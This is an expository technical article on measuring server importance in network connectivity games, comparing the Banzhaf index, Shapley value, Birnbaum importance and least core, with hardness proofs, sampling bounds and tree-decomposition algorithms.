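| Question | Concept | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can one failure break the connection? | Veto agents | yes, a's | no |
| If every server is as likely to be down as up, how likely is each to decide the outcome? | Banzhaf index | a 5/8, b 3/8, c and d 1/8 each | b 3/4, c and d 1/4 each |
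| If servers fail one by one in random order, how likely is each to be the one that breaks the connection? | Shapley value | a 7/12, b 3/12, c and d 1/12 each | b 2/3, c and d 1/6 each |
| What is the smallest set of failures that breaks the connection? | Least core | a | b with either c or d |

The last row relies on the result that, with two primary servers, the least core pays only agents in minimum vertex cuts.

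### Servers that fail half the time

Suppose each agent's server has a 50% chance of working tomorrow, independently of the others. Every set of surviving servers is then equally likely, so the chance of a connection is the share of coalitions that win. In Example A, that chance is 5/16.

A server i makes a difference only if the other surviving servers lose without it and win with it. Every set of survivors is equally likely, so the chance of this is i's Banzhaf index.

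The Banzhaf index of server i is therefore how much the chance of a connection rises when the server goes from certain to fail to certain to work. Protecting a server raises the chance by less than this, because the server might have worked anyway. If it had a 50% chance of working, the rise is half the index.

| Server | Connected if it fails | Connected if left alone | Connected if protected | Gain from protection | Banzhaf index |
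|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 5/16 | 5/8 | 5/16 | 5/8 |
| b | 1/8 | 5/16 | 1/2 | 3/16 | 3/8 |
| c or d | 1/4 | 5/16 | 3/8 | 1/16 | 1/8 |

Both original papers describe the index slightly inaccurately. In 2008, Bachrach and colleagues described it as the chance of a connection when server i is sure to survive, but for b that chance is 1/2, while the index is 3/8. In 2013, Bachrach and colleagues described it as the increase in the chance of a connection from guaranteeing that the server survives, but the index is twice that increase.

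All three readings rank the servers in the same order, so the advice about which single server to protect still holds. The factor of a half matters when protection costs money. If a lost connection cost $10,000, protecting server a would save $3,125 on average, but the 2013 wording implies $6,250.

### Birnbaum's importance

Reliability engineers have a more general version of this measure, which works for any failure rates. Rausand, in *Component Importance*, a set of lecture slides, credits it to Zygmund William Birnbaum, who proposed it in 1969. Let p_i be the chance that server i works, and let h be the resulting chance of a connection. In Example A,

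h = p_a × (p_b + p_c p_d − p_b p_c p_d),

where the bracket is the chance that at least one of the two routes beyond a is open. Birnbaum's importance of server i is the rate at which h rises with p_i. Because h is a straight-line function of each p_i, this rate equals the value of h when i works minus its value when i fails. It is also the probability that i is critical, meaning that the other servers are in a state where the connection depends on i.

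When every server has a 50% chance of working, Birnbaum's importance is the Banzhaf index. Owen (1975), in *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value*, proved this in game-theoretic terms, and *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) notes that the two definitions are identical.

A server's Birnbaum importance does not depend on its own reliability. To find what an administrator would gain by making the server perfectly reliable, Rausand multiplies the importance by 1 − p_i, the chance that the server fails. When the server is 50% reliable, 1 − p_i is the missing factor of a half.

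The distinction matters more when some servers are more reliable than others. Suppose server a in Example A works 99% of the time and the others work 50% of the time. Agent a's importance is still 5/8, but making its server perfectly reliable would raise the chance of a connection by only 0.6 percentage points, compared with 37 points for b's. Improving a single point of failure can therefore be a poor use of money if it almost never fails.

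These calculations all assume that failures are independent. Rausand warns that Birnbaum's definition does not work when servers can fail from a common cause. If b and c shared a power supply and always failed together, the route through c and d could not serve as a backup for b. The power supply would be a single point of failure, although it does not appear in the graph.

### The Shapley value as an average

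The Shapley value does not assume any particular failure rate. It averages a server's importance over all of them:

φ_i = ∫₀¹ (∂h/∂p_i)(p, …, p) dp.

Marichal and Mathonet (2012), in *Computing system signatures through reliability functions*, credit this formula to the game theorist Guillermo Owen. In *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, Owen (1972) called the function h the multilinear extension of a game. It equals v when every p_i is 0 or 1, and it extends v to values of p_i between 0 and 1.

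The formula works because all orders of arrival are equally likely if each agent arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. If agent i arrives at time p, each of the others has already arrived with probability p. The chance that i completes the connection therefore equals i's importance when every server works with probability p. Averaging this chance over i's possible arrival times gives its Shapley value.

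In Example A, agent a's importance is p + p² − p³, and its integral is 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 = 7/12, the same value as before. The table gives the results for all four agents.

| Agent | Importance at p | p = 0.5 (Banzhaf index) | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | Average over all p (Shapley value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | p + p² − p³ | 0.625 | 0.981 | 0.9998 | 0.583 |
| b | p − p³ | 0.375 | 0.171 | 0.020 | 0.250 |
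| c or d | p² − p³ | 0.125 | 0.081 | 0.010 | 0.083 |

Both indices understate how much more important agent a is than agent b in a reliable network. Agent a's Banzhaf index is less than twice b's, and its Shapley value is a little over twice b's. But if every server works 99% of the time, a is about fifty times as likely as b to be critical, because b matters only when the other route has failed.

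### Which failure breaks the connection?

The Shapley value also has a direct meaning for servers that fail one by one and are not repaired. In *Importance of system components and fault tree events*, Barlow and Proschan (1975) proposed an alternative to Birnbaum's measure of a component's importance, namely the probability that the component's failure is the one that brings the system down.

If all the servers have independent lifetimes with the same distribution, every order of failure is equally likely. If we reverse the order and treat each failure as an arrival, the server whose failure breaks the connection becomes the one whose arrival completes it. A server's Barlow-Proschan importance therefore equals its Shapley value. In Example A, the probability that a's failure is the one that disconnects s and t is 7/12.

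Marichal and Mathonet (2011), in *On the extensions of Barlow-Proschan importance index and system signature*, show that the result holds even when the lifetimes are dependent, as long as they are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the servers' names would not change the probabilities. For example, a hot summer that shortened every server's life in the same way would not affect the result.

These probabilities change if some servers last longer than others. Suppose each server in Example A has a constant failure rate, and a's rate is a third of each of the others'. By Marichal and Mathonet's formula, the probability that a's failure is the one that breaks the connection falls from 58% to 29%. For b it rises from 25% to 45%, and for c and d from 8% to 13% each. The connection is now most likely to break when b fails, although a is still the only server whose failure is always enough to break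 it.

In 2008, Bachrach and colleagues argued that the Banzhaf index suits networks better than the Shapley value because servers fail independently, but independent failures are compatible with both. The Banzhaf index describes a single moment at which each server is as likely to be down as up, while the Shapley value describes a network whose servers fail one after another without repair. In a 2013 footnote, Bachrach and colleagues accepted the Shapley value as a measure of reliability when the order of failures is uncertain.

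The choice between the Banzhaf index and the Shapley value can also depend on how the servers' unknown reliabilities are related. If each server's reliability is independent of the others and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a server's expected importance is its Banzhaf index. If all the servers share one such unknown reliability, perhaps because they are the same model, a server's expected importance is its Shapley value. Philip Straffin drew the same distinction for voters in the 1970s.

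### A ranking that reverses

Administrators usually know more than this, since a server that was down half the time would soon be replaced. The 50% assumption matters because it sometimes ranks the servers in the wrong order.

An example network has nine agents and two routes from s to t. One route goes through x and then z. The other goes through y and then three pairs of servers in succession, and needs only one working server from each pair.

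| | Importance of x | Importance of y |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 (Banzhaf index) | 0.395 | 0.316 |
| p = 0.9 | 0.114 | 0.184 |
| Average over all p (Shapley value) | 0.242 | 0.199 |

Both indices rank x above y, but at 90% reliability y is the better server to protect. The network fails 2.4% of the time with neither server protected, 1.3% with x protected, and 0.6% with y protected.

Which server is more important depends on what else its route needs. Server x is useful only if z works, which has probability p. Server y is useful only if all three pairs work, which has probability (2p − p²)³. The importance of x minus that of y is exactly p − (2p − p²)³. When reliability is below about 61%, x is more important because z is more likely to work than all three pairs are. Above that level, y is more important because both members of a pair rarely fail together when servers are reliable.

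You can also predict the order of importance in a reliable network from its smallest cuts. When failures are rare, the connection usually breaks with the fewest failures possible, which here is two, either x and y or z and y. Server y is in both of these cuts and x is in only one, so as reliability approaches 100%, y becomes twice as important as x. *An Importance Ranking for System Components Based upon Cuts* proposes a ranking based on minimal cuts and concludes that it has distinct advantages when components are highly reliable.

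The least core, which also depends on the smallest cuts, gives half the reward to y and the other half to x and z together. The nucleolus splits that second half evenly, so it ranks y first and the paired servers last. In this network, a concept designed to stop agents from leaving is a better guide to rare failures than either power index.

An administrator who roughly knows the failure rate can avoid the problem by calculating Birnbaum's importance at that rate. If the rate is uncertain but surely below 10%, the administrator can average it over values of p from 0.9 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1.

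### Protecting more than one server

Bachrach and colleagues advise administrators to focus on the servers with the highest indices. This advice is sound for choosing one server when each server is 50% reliable, but it can fail for choosing two.

Suppose s reaches a backbone hub through either u or v, and the hub reaches t through any one of w, x and y. (These are different servers from the x and y above.) If each server has a 50% chance of working, the chance that s and t are connected is 3/4 × 7/8 = 21/32. The Banzhaf index is 7/16 for u and v and 3/16 for each of the other three, so u and v rank highest.

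Protecting both u and v makes the first stage certain and leaves the second with probability 7/8. Protecting u alone does the same, so the money spent on v is wasted. Protecting u and w makes both stages certain.

The indices are misleading here because u and v are substitutes. Each index measures the value of protecting one server while the others remain unprotected, but protecting v adds nothing once u is protected.

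Measuring the influence of whole groups of servers also favours the wrong pair. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) defines such a measure for servers of any reliability, which reduces to the Banzhaf index for a single server at 50%. A group's influence is the probability that the other servers' states leave the connection dependent on the group. This is 7/8 for u and v but only 5/8 for u and w.

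This is because it compares a group that works with a group that fails completely. If u and v both fail, the connection is lost, but if u and w both fail, it has a 3/8 chance of surviving. Those figures are relevant to an administrator who fears losing the whole group at once. An administrator deciding which group to protect should instead compare against the network as it stands, by calculating the chance of a connection with each group protected and choosing the group that makes it highest.

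A quicker method is to protect the best single server, recalculate, and then choose the next. This works in the five-agent network, where v's importance falls to zero once u is protected, so the method chooses w, x or y next. It fails in the nine-agent network at 90% reliability, where it chooses y first and then x or z, giving a 99.7% chance of a connection. Protecting both x and z instead would make the connection certain. The method misses this pair because x and z are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is protected.

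Protecting a set of servers makes the connection certain exactly when the set is a winning coalition. If the budget covers the smallest winning coalition, an administrator can protect that coalition and ignore failure rates. With two primary servers, the smallest winning coalition is the route between them with the fewest agents, which a shortest-path method finds quickly.

With a smaller budget, it may be necessary to compare groups. A network of fifty agents has a manageable 1,225 pairs, but about ten billion groups of ten.

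### Why shortest paths are a poor guide

Network analysts often measure a server's importance by its betweenness, which is based on how many shortest paths pass through it. In Example A, the shortest path from s to t goes through a and b. If we count only paths between primary servers, a and b score 1 each, while c and d score 0.

This wrongly treats a and b as equally important, although the network can survive the loss of b but not of a. It also wrongly treats c and d as useless, although they are all that keeps s and t connected when b fails.

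More commonly, betweenness counts the shortest paths between all pairs of servers. Agent a then scores 5, b and c score 2 each, and d scores 1. Agents c and d now get some credit, but c looks as important as b and twice as important as d. In fact, b is more important than c or d for connecting s and t, and c and d are interchangeable.

The scores can also change when the winning coalitions stay the same. Suppose an engineer adds two backbone servers between b and t. They never fail, so the same coalitions win as before. But the route through b is now longer than the one through c and d. If we count only paths from s to t, b's score therefore falls from 1 to 0, and the scores of c and d rise from 0 to 1.

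Betweenness is a reasonable measure of which servers carry the most traffic when every message takes the shortest route. The indices instead measure how much the connection depends on each server when messages can take any open route.

The Shapley value gives different answers for different games, so using it does not by itself solve the problem. *Vulnerability and power on networks* (Bozzo, Franceschet and Rinaldi, 2013) defines the vulnerability of a group as its size minus the number of its neighbours, and uses the Shapley value to find each member's share. Its examples include dictatorships, in which many isolated people depend on a few. In Example A, b and c would each have a vulnerability of 1/6 and d a vulnerability of 0. These numbers reflect who depends on whom for contacts, and would be the same whichever servers were primary.

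### When someone chooses where to strike

A deliberate attacker looks for weak points and expects the administrator to respond, so random failure is the wrong model for such an attack. Suppose an eavesdropper can tap one server, and the administrator has to send a message from s to t without knowing which server is tapped. The eavesdropper wins if the message passes through that server.

Aziz and Sørensen call this a path intercept game. In Example B, the operator can send the message through b or through c and d. An eavesdropper who always tapped b would catch nothing once the operator noticed and switched routes. The eavesdropper's best plan is to tap b half the time and split the other half between c and d in any proportions, which gives a 50% chance of catching the message on either route. The operator's best plan is to use each route half the time, which keeps that chance from rising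 above 50%.

These tapping probabilities are exactly the divisions in the least core of Example B. The eavesdropper wants to maximize the smallest total probability on any route, and a least-core division maximizes the smallest total payment to any winning coalition, so both problems have the same linear program, with probabilities in place of payments. The least-core value of 1/2 is the chance that the message gets through.

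The power indices would give the eavesdropper a worse plan. If the eavesdropper followed the Shapley value and tapped b two thirds of the time, the operator would send everything through c and d, and the eavesdropper would catch only a third of the messages.

Aziz and Sørensen suggest that the nucleolus is the best of these plans because it gains the most if the opponent makes a mistake. That is no reason to prefer it in Example B, where it taps c and d a quarter of the time each. The operator has only two routes, and either one is a best reply, so the operator cannot make a mistake.

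The same reasoning works with more primary servers if the operator has to choose a winning coalition and the eavesdropper tries to tap one of its members. In Example C, the operator uses two of the three servers. An eavesdropper who taps each server a third of the time catches the operator two thirds of the time, so the operator escapes with probability 1/3, which is again the least-core value.

The roles can also be reversed, with the administrator inspecting servers and an intruder trying to get through. The game began in roughly this form, when Washburn and Wood (1995), in *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*, modelled forces that set up an inspection point to catch drug smugglers and allowed for inspections that sometimes miss. Aziz and Sørensen explain that when inspections can miss, how often the inspector checks each place in the chosen cut should be proportional to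 1 divided by its detection rate. If inspecting b in Example B caught an intruder only half the time, while inspecting c or d always worked, the administrator should inspect b two thirds of the time and c or d the remaining third. The intruder would then have a one-third chance of being caught on either route.

Unlike eavesdropping, disabling a server causes damage that the operator can see and route around. Disabling one server in Example B therefore achieves nothing. The attacker has to disable a whole cut, such as b and c.

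In the five-agent network, an attacker who can disable two servers will choose u and v. If either is protected, the attacker would have to disable w, x and y instead. Protecting both u and w ensures that s and t stay connected even if all the other agents' servers are disabled, so the best pair to protect against random failure is also the best pair to protect against this attacker.

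## Computing the indices in large networks

Veto agents are easy to find even in a large network. The indices are harder to compute because they depend on the number of coalitions or orders in which an agent is critical, and nobody knows a fast way to count these that works for every network.

### Why exact counting is hard

Bachrach and colleagues prove that computing either index is #P-complete. One half of the proof shows that each index can be found by counting coalitions or orderings that are easy to check. Multiplying an agent's Banzhaf index by 2^(n−1) gives the number of coalitions in which it is critical. Two searches, one with the agent's server and one without it, show whether the agent is critical in a given coalition. Multiplying its Shapley value by n! gives the number of orderings of the agents in which it completes the connection.

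The other half is a reduction from counting set covers. Given a collection of sets, a cover is a selection of them that together contains every item. Finding a cover is trivial, since the whole collection is one, but counting the covers is #P-complete. The paper's example has five items and four sets:

S1 = {1, 3}, S2 = {1, 2, 3}, S3 = {3, 5}, S4 = {3, 4, 5}.

The reduction turns the sets into a network as follows.

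1. For each item, create a primary server.
2. For each set, create a standard server with its own agent, and link it to the servers of the items in that set.
3. Link all the set servers to one another.
4. Add one more agent, q, and link q's server to every set server.
5. Add one more primary server, 0, and link it only to q.

Server 0's only neighbour is q, so every coalition without q loses, and q is critical in every winning coalition. A coalition that includes q wins exactly when its sets form a cover. If they do, every item's server has a link to a set server, and the set servers can reach one another and, through q, server 0. If the sets miss an item, that item's server has no neighbour in the coalition and is cut off. The number of covers therefore equals the number of coalitions in which q is critical.

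In the example, only S2 contains item 2 and only S4 contains item 4, so every cover needs both. Together they contain all five items, so S1 and S3 are optional and there are four covers. Agent q belongs to 16 coalitions, so its Banzhaf index is 4/16. A fast way to compute that index would therefore also give a fast way to count the covers, by multiplying the index by 16. The same method would work for any collection of sets, using the corresponding number of coalitions.

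This network has many primary servers. The indices remain hard to compute with only two, s and t, although the nucleolus becomes easy. Suppose the servers between s and t form two layers. Server s links to everything in the first layer, t links to everything in the second, and all other links run from one layer to the other. A coalition loses exactly when no two of its servers share a link, so the losing coalitions are the independent sets of a two-layer graph. Counting these sets is also #P-complete. Adding one agent in series, like q, turns the count of winning coalitions into that agent's Banzhaf index.

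### From the Banzhaf index to the Shapley value

The Shapley value weights covers of different sizes differently, so the number of covers cannot be worked out from a single value. In *Spanning connectivity games*, Aziz, Lashich and colleagues (2009) solve this problem by using the Shapley values of several slightly larger games. They prove the result for a game whose players are links, and note that the same argument applies to the vertex connectivity game.

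Let N_r be the number of covers that use r of the n sets, and put i extra agents in a line between q and server 0. Agent q now completes the connection exactly when all the extra agents and a cover have arrived before it. Each cover with r sets accounts for (r + i)! (n − r)! orders, so

Σ (r + i)! (n − r)! N_r = (n + i + 1)! × φ_q,

where the sum runs over r from 0 to n. Taking i = 0, 1, …, n gives n + 1 equations for the n + 1 unknown numbers N_0 to N_n. Aziz and colleagues show that the equations are independent, so solving them gives every N_r, and adding these up gives the number of covers. A fast method for the Shapley value would therefore count covers quickly too.

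No single set in the example contains every item, so only N_2, N_3 and N_4 are unknown. The essential agents are q, the owners of S2 and S4, and any extra agents, so q's Shapley value is 1/3 with no extra agents, 1/4 with one and 1/5 with two. The equations are

4N_2 + 6N_3 + 24N_4 = 40,
12N_2 + 24N_3 + 120N_4 = 180,
48N_2 + 120N_3 + 720N_4 = 1,008.

Their only solution is N_2 = 1, N_3 = 2 and N_4 = 1, which again gives four covers.

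The method works only if every winning coalition must include the extra agents. In 2013, Bachrach and colleagues described the extra agent as a dummy whose server has no links. A dummy is a null player, so q's Shapley value would stay at 1/3 however many dummies one added, and the extra equations would add no information. The theorem is still correct, because adding essential servers is just as easy.

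### Estimating the indices by sampling

The hardness results apply to computing the indices exactly. In *Approximating power indices*, Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues (2009) estimate an agent's Banzhaf index by drawing random coalitions that contain the agent, tossing a coin to decide whether each other agent joins. The estimate is the share of these coalitions in which the agent is critical. For the Shapley value, they draw random orders of the agents and count how often the agent completes the connection.

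Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an estimate is likely to be from the true index. With k independent samples,

P(|estimate − β_i| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2kε²).

Taking k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) samples keeps this probability at or below δ. By this formula, an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence requires 18,445 samples. The required sample size does not depend on the number of agents, although each search takes longer in a larger network. Halving the error requires four times as many samples.

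That guarantee covers one agent. To be 95% confident about all n agents, one can replace δ with δ/n, which raises the number of samples for fifty agents to 38,005. One can use the same random orders for every agent, because exactly one agent completes the connection in each order. A program can find that agent by testing whether the first half of the order wins and then repeatedly halving the remaining range, which takes six searches with fifty agents.

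A newer approach samples individual coalitions instead of orders and reuses each one for every agent. It draws a coalition size at random, then a coalition of that size, and compares the winning coalitions that contain each agent with those that do not. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) proves that, for a given number of coalitions, the variance of the resulting Shapley estimates grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of agents. With fifty agents and values of 0 and 1, its bound is about 9.2 divided by the number of coalitions. An estimate from random orders has a variance of at most 1/4 divided by the number of orders, or 1.5 divided by the number of searches if each order takes six. By these bounds, random orders remain the better choice for connectivity games. Reusing coalitions should help more in games where finding every agent's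 contribution in an order takes more computation.

In practice, sampling is often more accurate than Hoeffding's inequality guarantees. Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues tested their method on random weighted voting games with 10 to 13 players, running it 10,000 times on each. In one ten-player game, they allowed errors above 0.025 in up to 2.5% of runs, but the Banzhaf estimates were off by that much in only 0.04%. About a quarter of the prescribed samples was typically enough. The formula usually gives more samples than necessary because it must also work for an index of one half, where estimates vary most.

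They also show that no method can do much better if it can only check whether coalitions win. Suppose an agent is critical in only a randomly chosen fraction of coalitions, and that fraction shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n. A polynomial number of checks will almost certainly miss all the coalitions where the agent is critical, so the agent will look like a null player. Methods that do not use randomness do even worse, since they need exponentially many checks to guarantee an error much below 1/√n. These limits do not apply to methods that use the structure of the network.

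### When sampling finds nothing

In a chain of 21 essential servers, each server has a Banzhaf index of 1/2^20, or about one in a million. If we sample 18,445 coalitions, there is a 98% chance that a given server is critical in none of them. Its estimated index would then be zero, which is well within 0.01 of the true value but is also the estimate for a useless server.

Telling the two apart requires a small relative error, one that is small compared with the index itself. Estimating one of these indices to within 10% of its value with 95% confidence takes about 1.2 billion samples by the Chernoff bound, a standard result. An older analysis of random orders used Chebyshev's inequality, which is weaker, and *Game-Theoretically Secure Distributed Protocols for Fair Allocation in Coalitional Games* (2024) replaced it with the Chernoff bound. The difference is largest at high confidence. For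 the chain, 99.9% confidence would take about 105 billion samples by Chebyshev's inequality but 2.4 billion by the Chernoff bound.

When veto agents cause the problem, treating the m veto agents as backbone servers and sampling only the other agents takes much less computation. Multiplying another agent's index in this smaller game by 2^(−m) gives its index in the original game. A veto agent's index is the share of winning coalitions in the smaller game multiplied by 2^(1−m). In the chain, no agents are left to sample, so the result is exact.

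Every server in the chain has a Shapley value of 1/21, which causes no difficulty, but the value can be tiny in other networks. Suppose s can reach t through any of ten single servers or through a chain of eleven. A server in the chain of eleven completes the connection only if the other ten servers in that chain arrive before it and all ten single servers arrive after it. Its Shapley value is therefore 1/3,879,876. This network also has no veto agents to set aside.

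This hardly matters for dividing money, because that server's share of 10,000 dollars is about a quarter of a cent. It matters more to someone who wants to know whether a server has any importance. With two primary servers and no backbone servers, an agent's index is positive exactly when its server lies on a route from s to t without shortcuts, where a shortcut is a link between two servers that are not next to each other on the route. Deciding whether such a route exists is NP-complete. An estimate with a guaranteed relative error would have to be zero whenever the index is zero, so a fast method that produced such estimates for every network would also solve this problem.

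Relative guarantees are possible in some related games. *Approximating the Shapley Value of Minimum Cost Spanning Tree Games* (2026) gives one for players who save money by sharing the links that connect them to a common source. The method averages over random orders of the players. For one of its guarantees, the number of orders required is polynomial, but it grows with the sixth power of the number of players and exceeds 14 billion for fifty players.

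### Networks that are nearly trees

Exact calculation is fast in a tree, and it can also be fast in a network that is nearly a tree. In Example A, servers a and t separate b from c and d, so one only needs to count how many coalitions on each side join a to t. Suppose a has joined the coalition. On one side, b is either in or out, and a can reach t if b is in. On the other side, c and d give four possibilities, and a can reach t only if both are in. The number of winning coalitions is therefore 1 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 5, where the first term counts those with b and the second those without b.

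Large networks often have many such separating groups. A *tree decomposition* arranges groups of vertices, called bags, into a tree that meets three conditions:

1. Every vertex is in at least one bag.
2. The two ends of every link appear together in some bag.
3. The bags that contain any one vertex form a connected part of the tree.

The width of the decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the *treewidth* of a graph is the smallest width of any of its decompositions. A tree with at least one link has treewidth 1. For Example A, the bags {s, a}, {a, b, t}, {a, c, t} and {c, d, t}, arranged in a line, give a width of 2, which is the smallest possible because the graph contains a cycle.

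In the set-cover network, by contrast, q and the set servers all link to one another. A tree decomposition must put them all in a single bag, so the treewidth grows with the number of sets. Low treewidth therefore rules out the networks used in the hardness proof.

### The game of Amer and Giménez

van der Zanden, Bodlaender and Hamers (2022), in *Efficiently Computing the Shapley Value of Connectivity Games in Low-Treewidth Graphs*, use tree decompositions to calculate exact Shapley values, but for a different game. Amer and Giménez (2004), in *A connectivity game for graphs*, introduced it. Every vertex belongs to a player, and there are no primary or backbone vertices. A coalition wins if it has at least two members and its own members form a connected set.

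This game is not monotone. If five players are linked in a line, players 1 and 2 win together, but they lose if player 4 joins them, because 4 has no link to either. They win again once player 3 joins. Since a player can break a connection as well as make one, Amer and Giménez measure the two effects separately. Player 1, at the end of the line, makes a connection in 6 of the 120 orders in which the players can join and breaks one in 14, so its Shapley value is −1/15. If the reward were divided by Shapley value, player 1 would have to pay the others.

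Researchers have mainly used the game to rank people in covert networks. In *Computational Analysis of Connectivity Games*, Michalak, Rahwan and colleagues describe one such ranking for the group behind the 2002 Bali bombing. It placed the group's bomb expert in the top five and a suicide bomber third, while the usual network measures ranked both low. This is weak evidence for the method because it comes from one network whose important members were already known.

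Michalak and colleagues proved that computing the Shapley value is #P-hard in this game too. Their proof also adds players and solves linear equations, but the added players need no links, because an unlinked player disconnects any connected coalition it joins.

Their exact method saves time by listing only the connected coalitions. It took 38 minutes on a network of 36 people associated with the September 11 attacks, compared with weeks for a general method. The method saves less time when more coalitions are connected. In a star, where one central player links to all the others, the centre forms a connected coalition with any group of the others, so about half of all coalitions are connected even though the graph is a tree.

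### Counting with tables

The method of van der Zanden and colleagues counts coalitions in groups instead of listing them one by one. It works through the tree decomposition from the outermost bags to a chosen root. At each bag, it takes the coalitions within the part of the network covered so far and groups them by which of the bag's servers they include, which of those servers they already connect to one another, and how many members they have. A table for each bag stores only the number of coalitions in each group. Four operations are enough to build all the tables.

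1. **Leaf.** The bag contains one server, so the table starts with the empty coalition and the coalition of that server alone.
2. **Introduce.** A server v enters the bag. Each group gives rise to coalitions without v and coalitions with v, and v joins together any pieces of the coalition to which it has links.
3. **Forget.** A server v leaves the bag. If v was the last server in the bag from its piece of the coalition and another piece remains, the two can never meet, so the method discards the coalition. Otherwise it merges groups that no longer differ.
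4. **Join.** Two branches with the same bag meet. The method multiplies the counts of groups that include the same servers from the bag, combines their connections, and adds their sizes without counting the shared servers twice.

If the root bag contains only server v, the final table gives the number of winning coalitions of each size with v and without it. These numbers determine v's Shapley value:

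φ_v = Σ [k! (n − k − 1)! / n!] × [W_v(k + 1) − W_−v(k)],

where k runs from 0 to n − 1, W_v(k + 1) counts the winning coalitions of size k + 1 that contain v, and W_−v(k) counts those of size k that do not. The formula holds for any simple game. In Example A, agent b belongs to one winning coalition of size 2, two of size 3 and one of size 4, and one winning coalition of size 3 excludes it. Its value is 1/12 + 2/12 + (1 − 1)/4 = 3/12, as before. Replacing the factorial weights with 1/2^(n−1) gives the Banzhaf index.

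For a graph with n vertices and treewidth w, the method takes 2^(O(w log w)) × n^4 log n steps, which is polynomial in n for any fixed treewidth. It computes the values of all the vertices within the same bound by saving the tables and reusing them with different roots. The factor log w in the exponent comes from tracking which servers are connected, and it is an open question whether a better method could avoid it.

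### Adapting the tables to primary servers

van der Zanden and colleagues do not consider primary servers, but their tables should need only a few changes to handle them.

Primary and backbone servers are always present, so introducing one would not split coalitions into those with and without it, or add to a coalition's size. The table would also have to record which pieces of a coalition contain a primary server.

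The main change is to the rule for discarding coalitions. In the vertex connectivity game, a separate piece with no primary server does not stop the coalition from winning, so the coalition should stay in the table when the last server of such a piece leaves the bag. If the piece contains a primary server, the coalition has lost unless the piece contains all of them. Putting one chosen primary server into every bag makes this easy to check. A piece with no server left in the bag then cannot contain the chosen one, so if it contains any other primary server, the coalition has lost.

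The extra server raises the width by at most one, and recording which pieces contain primary servers multiplies the number of groups by at most 2^(w+2). The running time would therefore have the same form as before and would not depend separately on the number of primary servers. Computing the indices would be practical even with hundreds of primary servers, as long as the treewidth was small.

### Running times

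van der Zanden and colleagues tested their program on covert networks and on artificial graphs from a programming competition. The table gives some of the times for computing the Shapley values of all the vertices. They do not include the time needed to find a tree decomposition. Finding the best one is NP-hard in general, but existing programs do it quickly for many graphs.

| Network | Vertices | Links | Treewidth | Seconds |
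|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian gang members | 65 | 113 | 3 | 0.6 |
| September 11 attacks | 69 | 163 | 8 | 5.3 |
| Islamic State members in Europe | 77 | 274 | 13 | 38.7 |
| Drug users | 193 | 273 | 8 | 119.4 |
| Artificial graph | 106 | 399 | 10 | 50.0 |
| Artificial graph | 139 | 202 | 7 | 2,262 |
| Artificial graph | 990 | 1,258 | 6 | 30,255 |

The largest graph took more than eight hours despite its low treewidth, because the number of steps grows with the fourth power of the number of vertices. Size and treewidth predict the running time only roughly. The graph with 139 vertices took 45 times as long as the one with 106, although its treewidth was lower. Another covert network had only 79 vertices, but its treewidth of at least 19 made the computation infeasible.

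An earlier study estimated the values for the September 11 network from 10,000 random orders, which took five minutes. The exact calculation took 5.3 seconds, though the two times come from different programs and give only a rough comparison. The exact method also removes the sampling error, which could be large. Because a player in this game can subtract 1 as well as add 1, Hoeffding's inequality allows twice the error it would if players could only add. For 10,000 ordinary random orders, the bound is 0.027 for each person at 95% confidence, while the average share among 69 people is only 0.014. The actual errors were probably smaller, but the bound is too loose to support a detailed ranking.

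van der Zanden and colleagues expect covert networks to suit their method because a group that wants to avoid detection keeps its links sparse. Computer networks vary more. A ring has a treewidth of 2 however many servers it contains, but a square grid of 400 servers has a treewidth of 20, and so does any group of 21 servers that all link to one another. For networks like the last two, sampling is the more practical choice.

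### Shortcuts for other games

A connectivity game that is equivalent to a weighted vote has a different shortcut. Example A corresponds to votes of 3, 2, 1 and 1 with a quota of 5. To find the Banzhaf index of b, which has 2 votes, one multiplies a factor for each other agent:

(1 + x³)(1 + x)(1 + x) = 1 + 2x + x² + x³ + 2x⁴ + x⁵.

The coefficient of x^k is the number of coalitions with k votes. Agent b is critical when the others have 3 or 4 votes, which happens in 1 + 2 = 3 of the 8 cases, so its index is 3/8.

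*Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (2025) speeds up this kind of calculation. For n players and a quota of Q, it reduces the time to compute all the Banzhaf indices from the order of nQ steps to n + Q log Q. With 1,000 players and a quota of 10,000, that is about 134,000 steps instead of 10 million, ignoring constant factors. The time for the Shapley values falls from n²Q to nQ log Q. This is of limited use for networks, because even a network with two separate routes of two agents each cannot be represented by a weighted vote.

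Loebl (2026), in *Shapley Meets Tutte*, gives exact formulas for a game whose players are links, and in which a set of links is worth more if it is larger and leaves fewer separate pieces. The formulas express each link's Shapley value using the chromatic polynomial, which counts the ways to colour a graph so that linked vertices have different colours, and the more general Tutte polynomial. Evaluating these polynomials is #P-hard in general, and Loebl knows no efficient way to calculate even the total value of the game. Loebl suggests treating the Shapley values as claims on a profit whose size the owners already know, but the owners would still need to compute those claims.

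## How the answers change when the game is defined differently

In Loebl's version, the players own links instead of servers. Other researchers have added costs, let players fail, or rewarded them for breaking a connection. Each change can alter who gets paid, even when the network stays the same.

### When the players own links

In Example B, server a never fails, but only one link joins it to s. If every link has its own agent, the owner of that link is a veto agent. The core is then no longer empty, and it gives that owner the whole reward.

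In the *spanning connectivity game* of Aziz and colleagues, the players are links and every server is important, so a coalition wins if its links connect all the servers. A winning coalition must therefore contain a spanning tree, a set of links that connects every server without forming a cycle. In the ring of Example C, any five of the six links win.

The power indices are still hard to compute. The proof uses one extra link, much as the set-cover proof used agent q. The link attaches a new server to a network, and from its Banzhaf index we can calculate how many sets of links connect the original network. Counting those sets is #P-complete, even for networks that can be drawn without any links crossing. Computing the Shapley value is also #P-complete.

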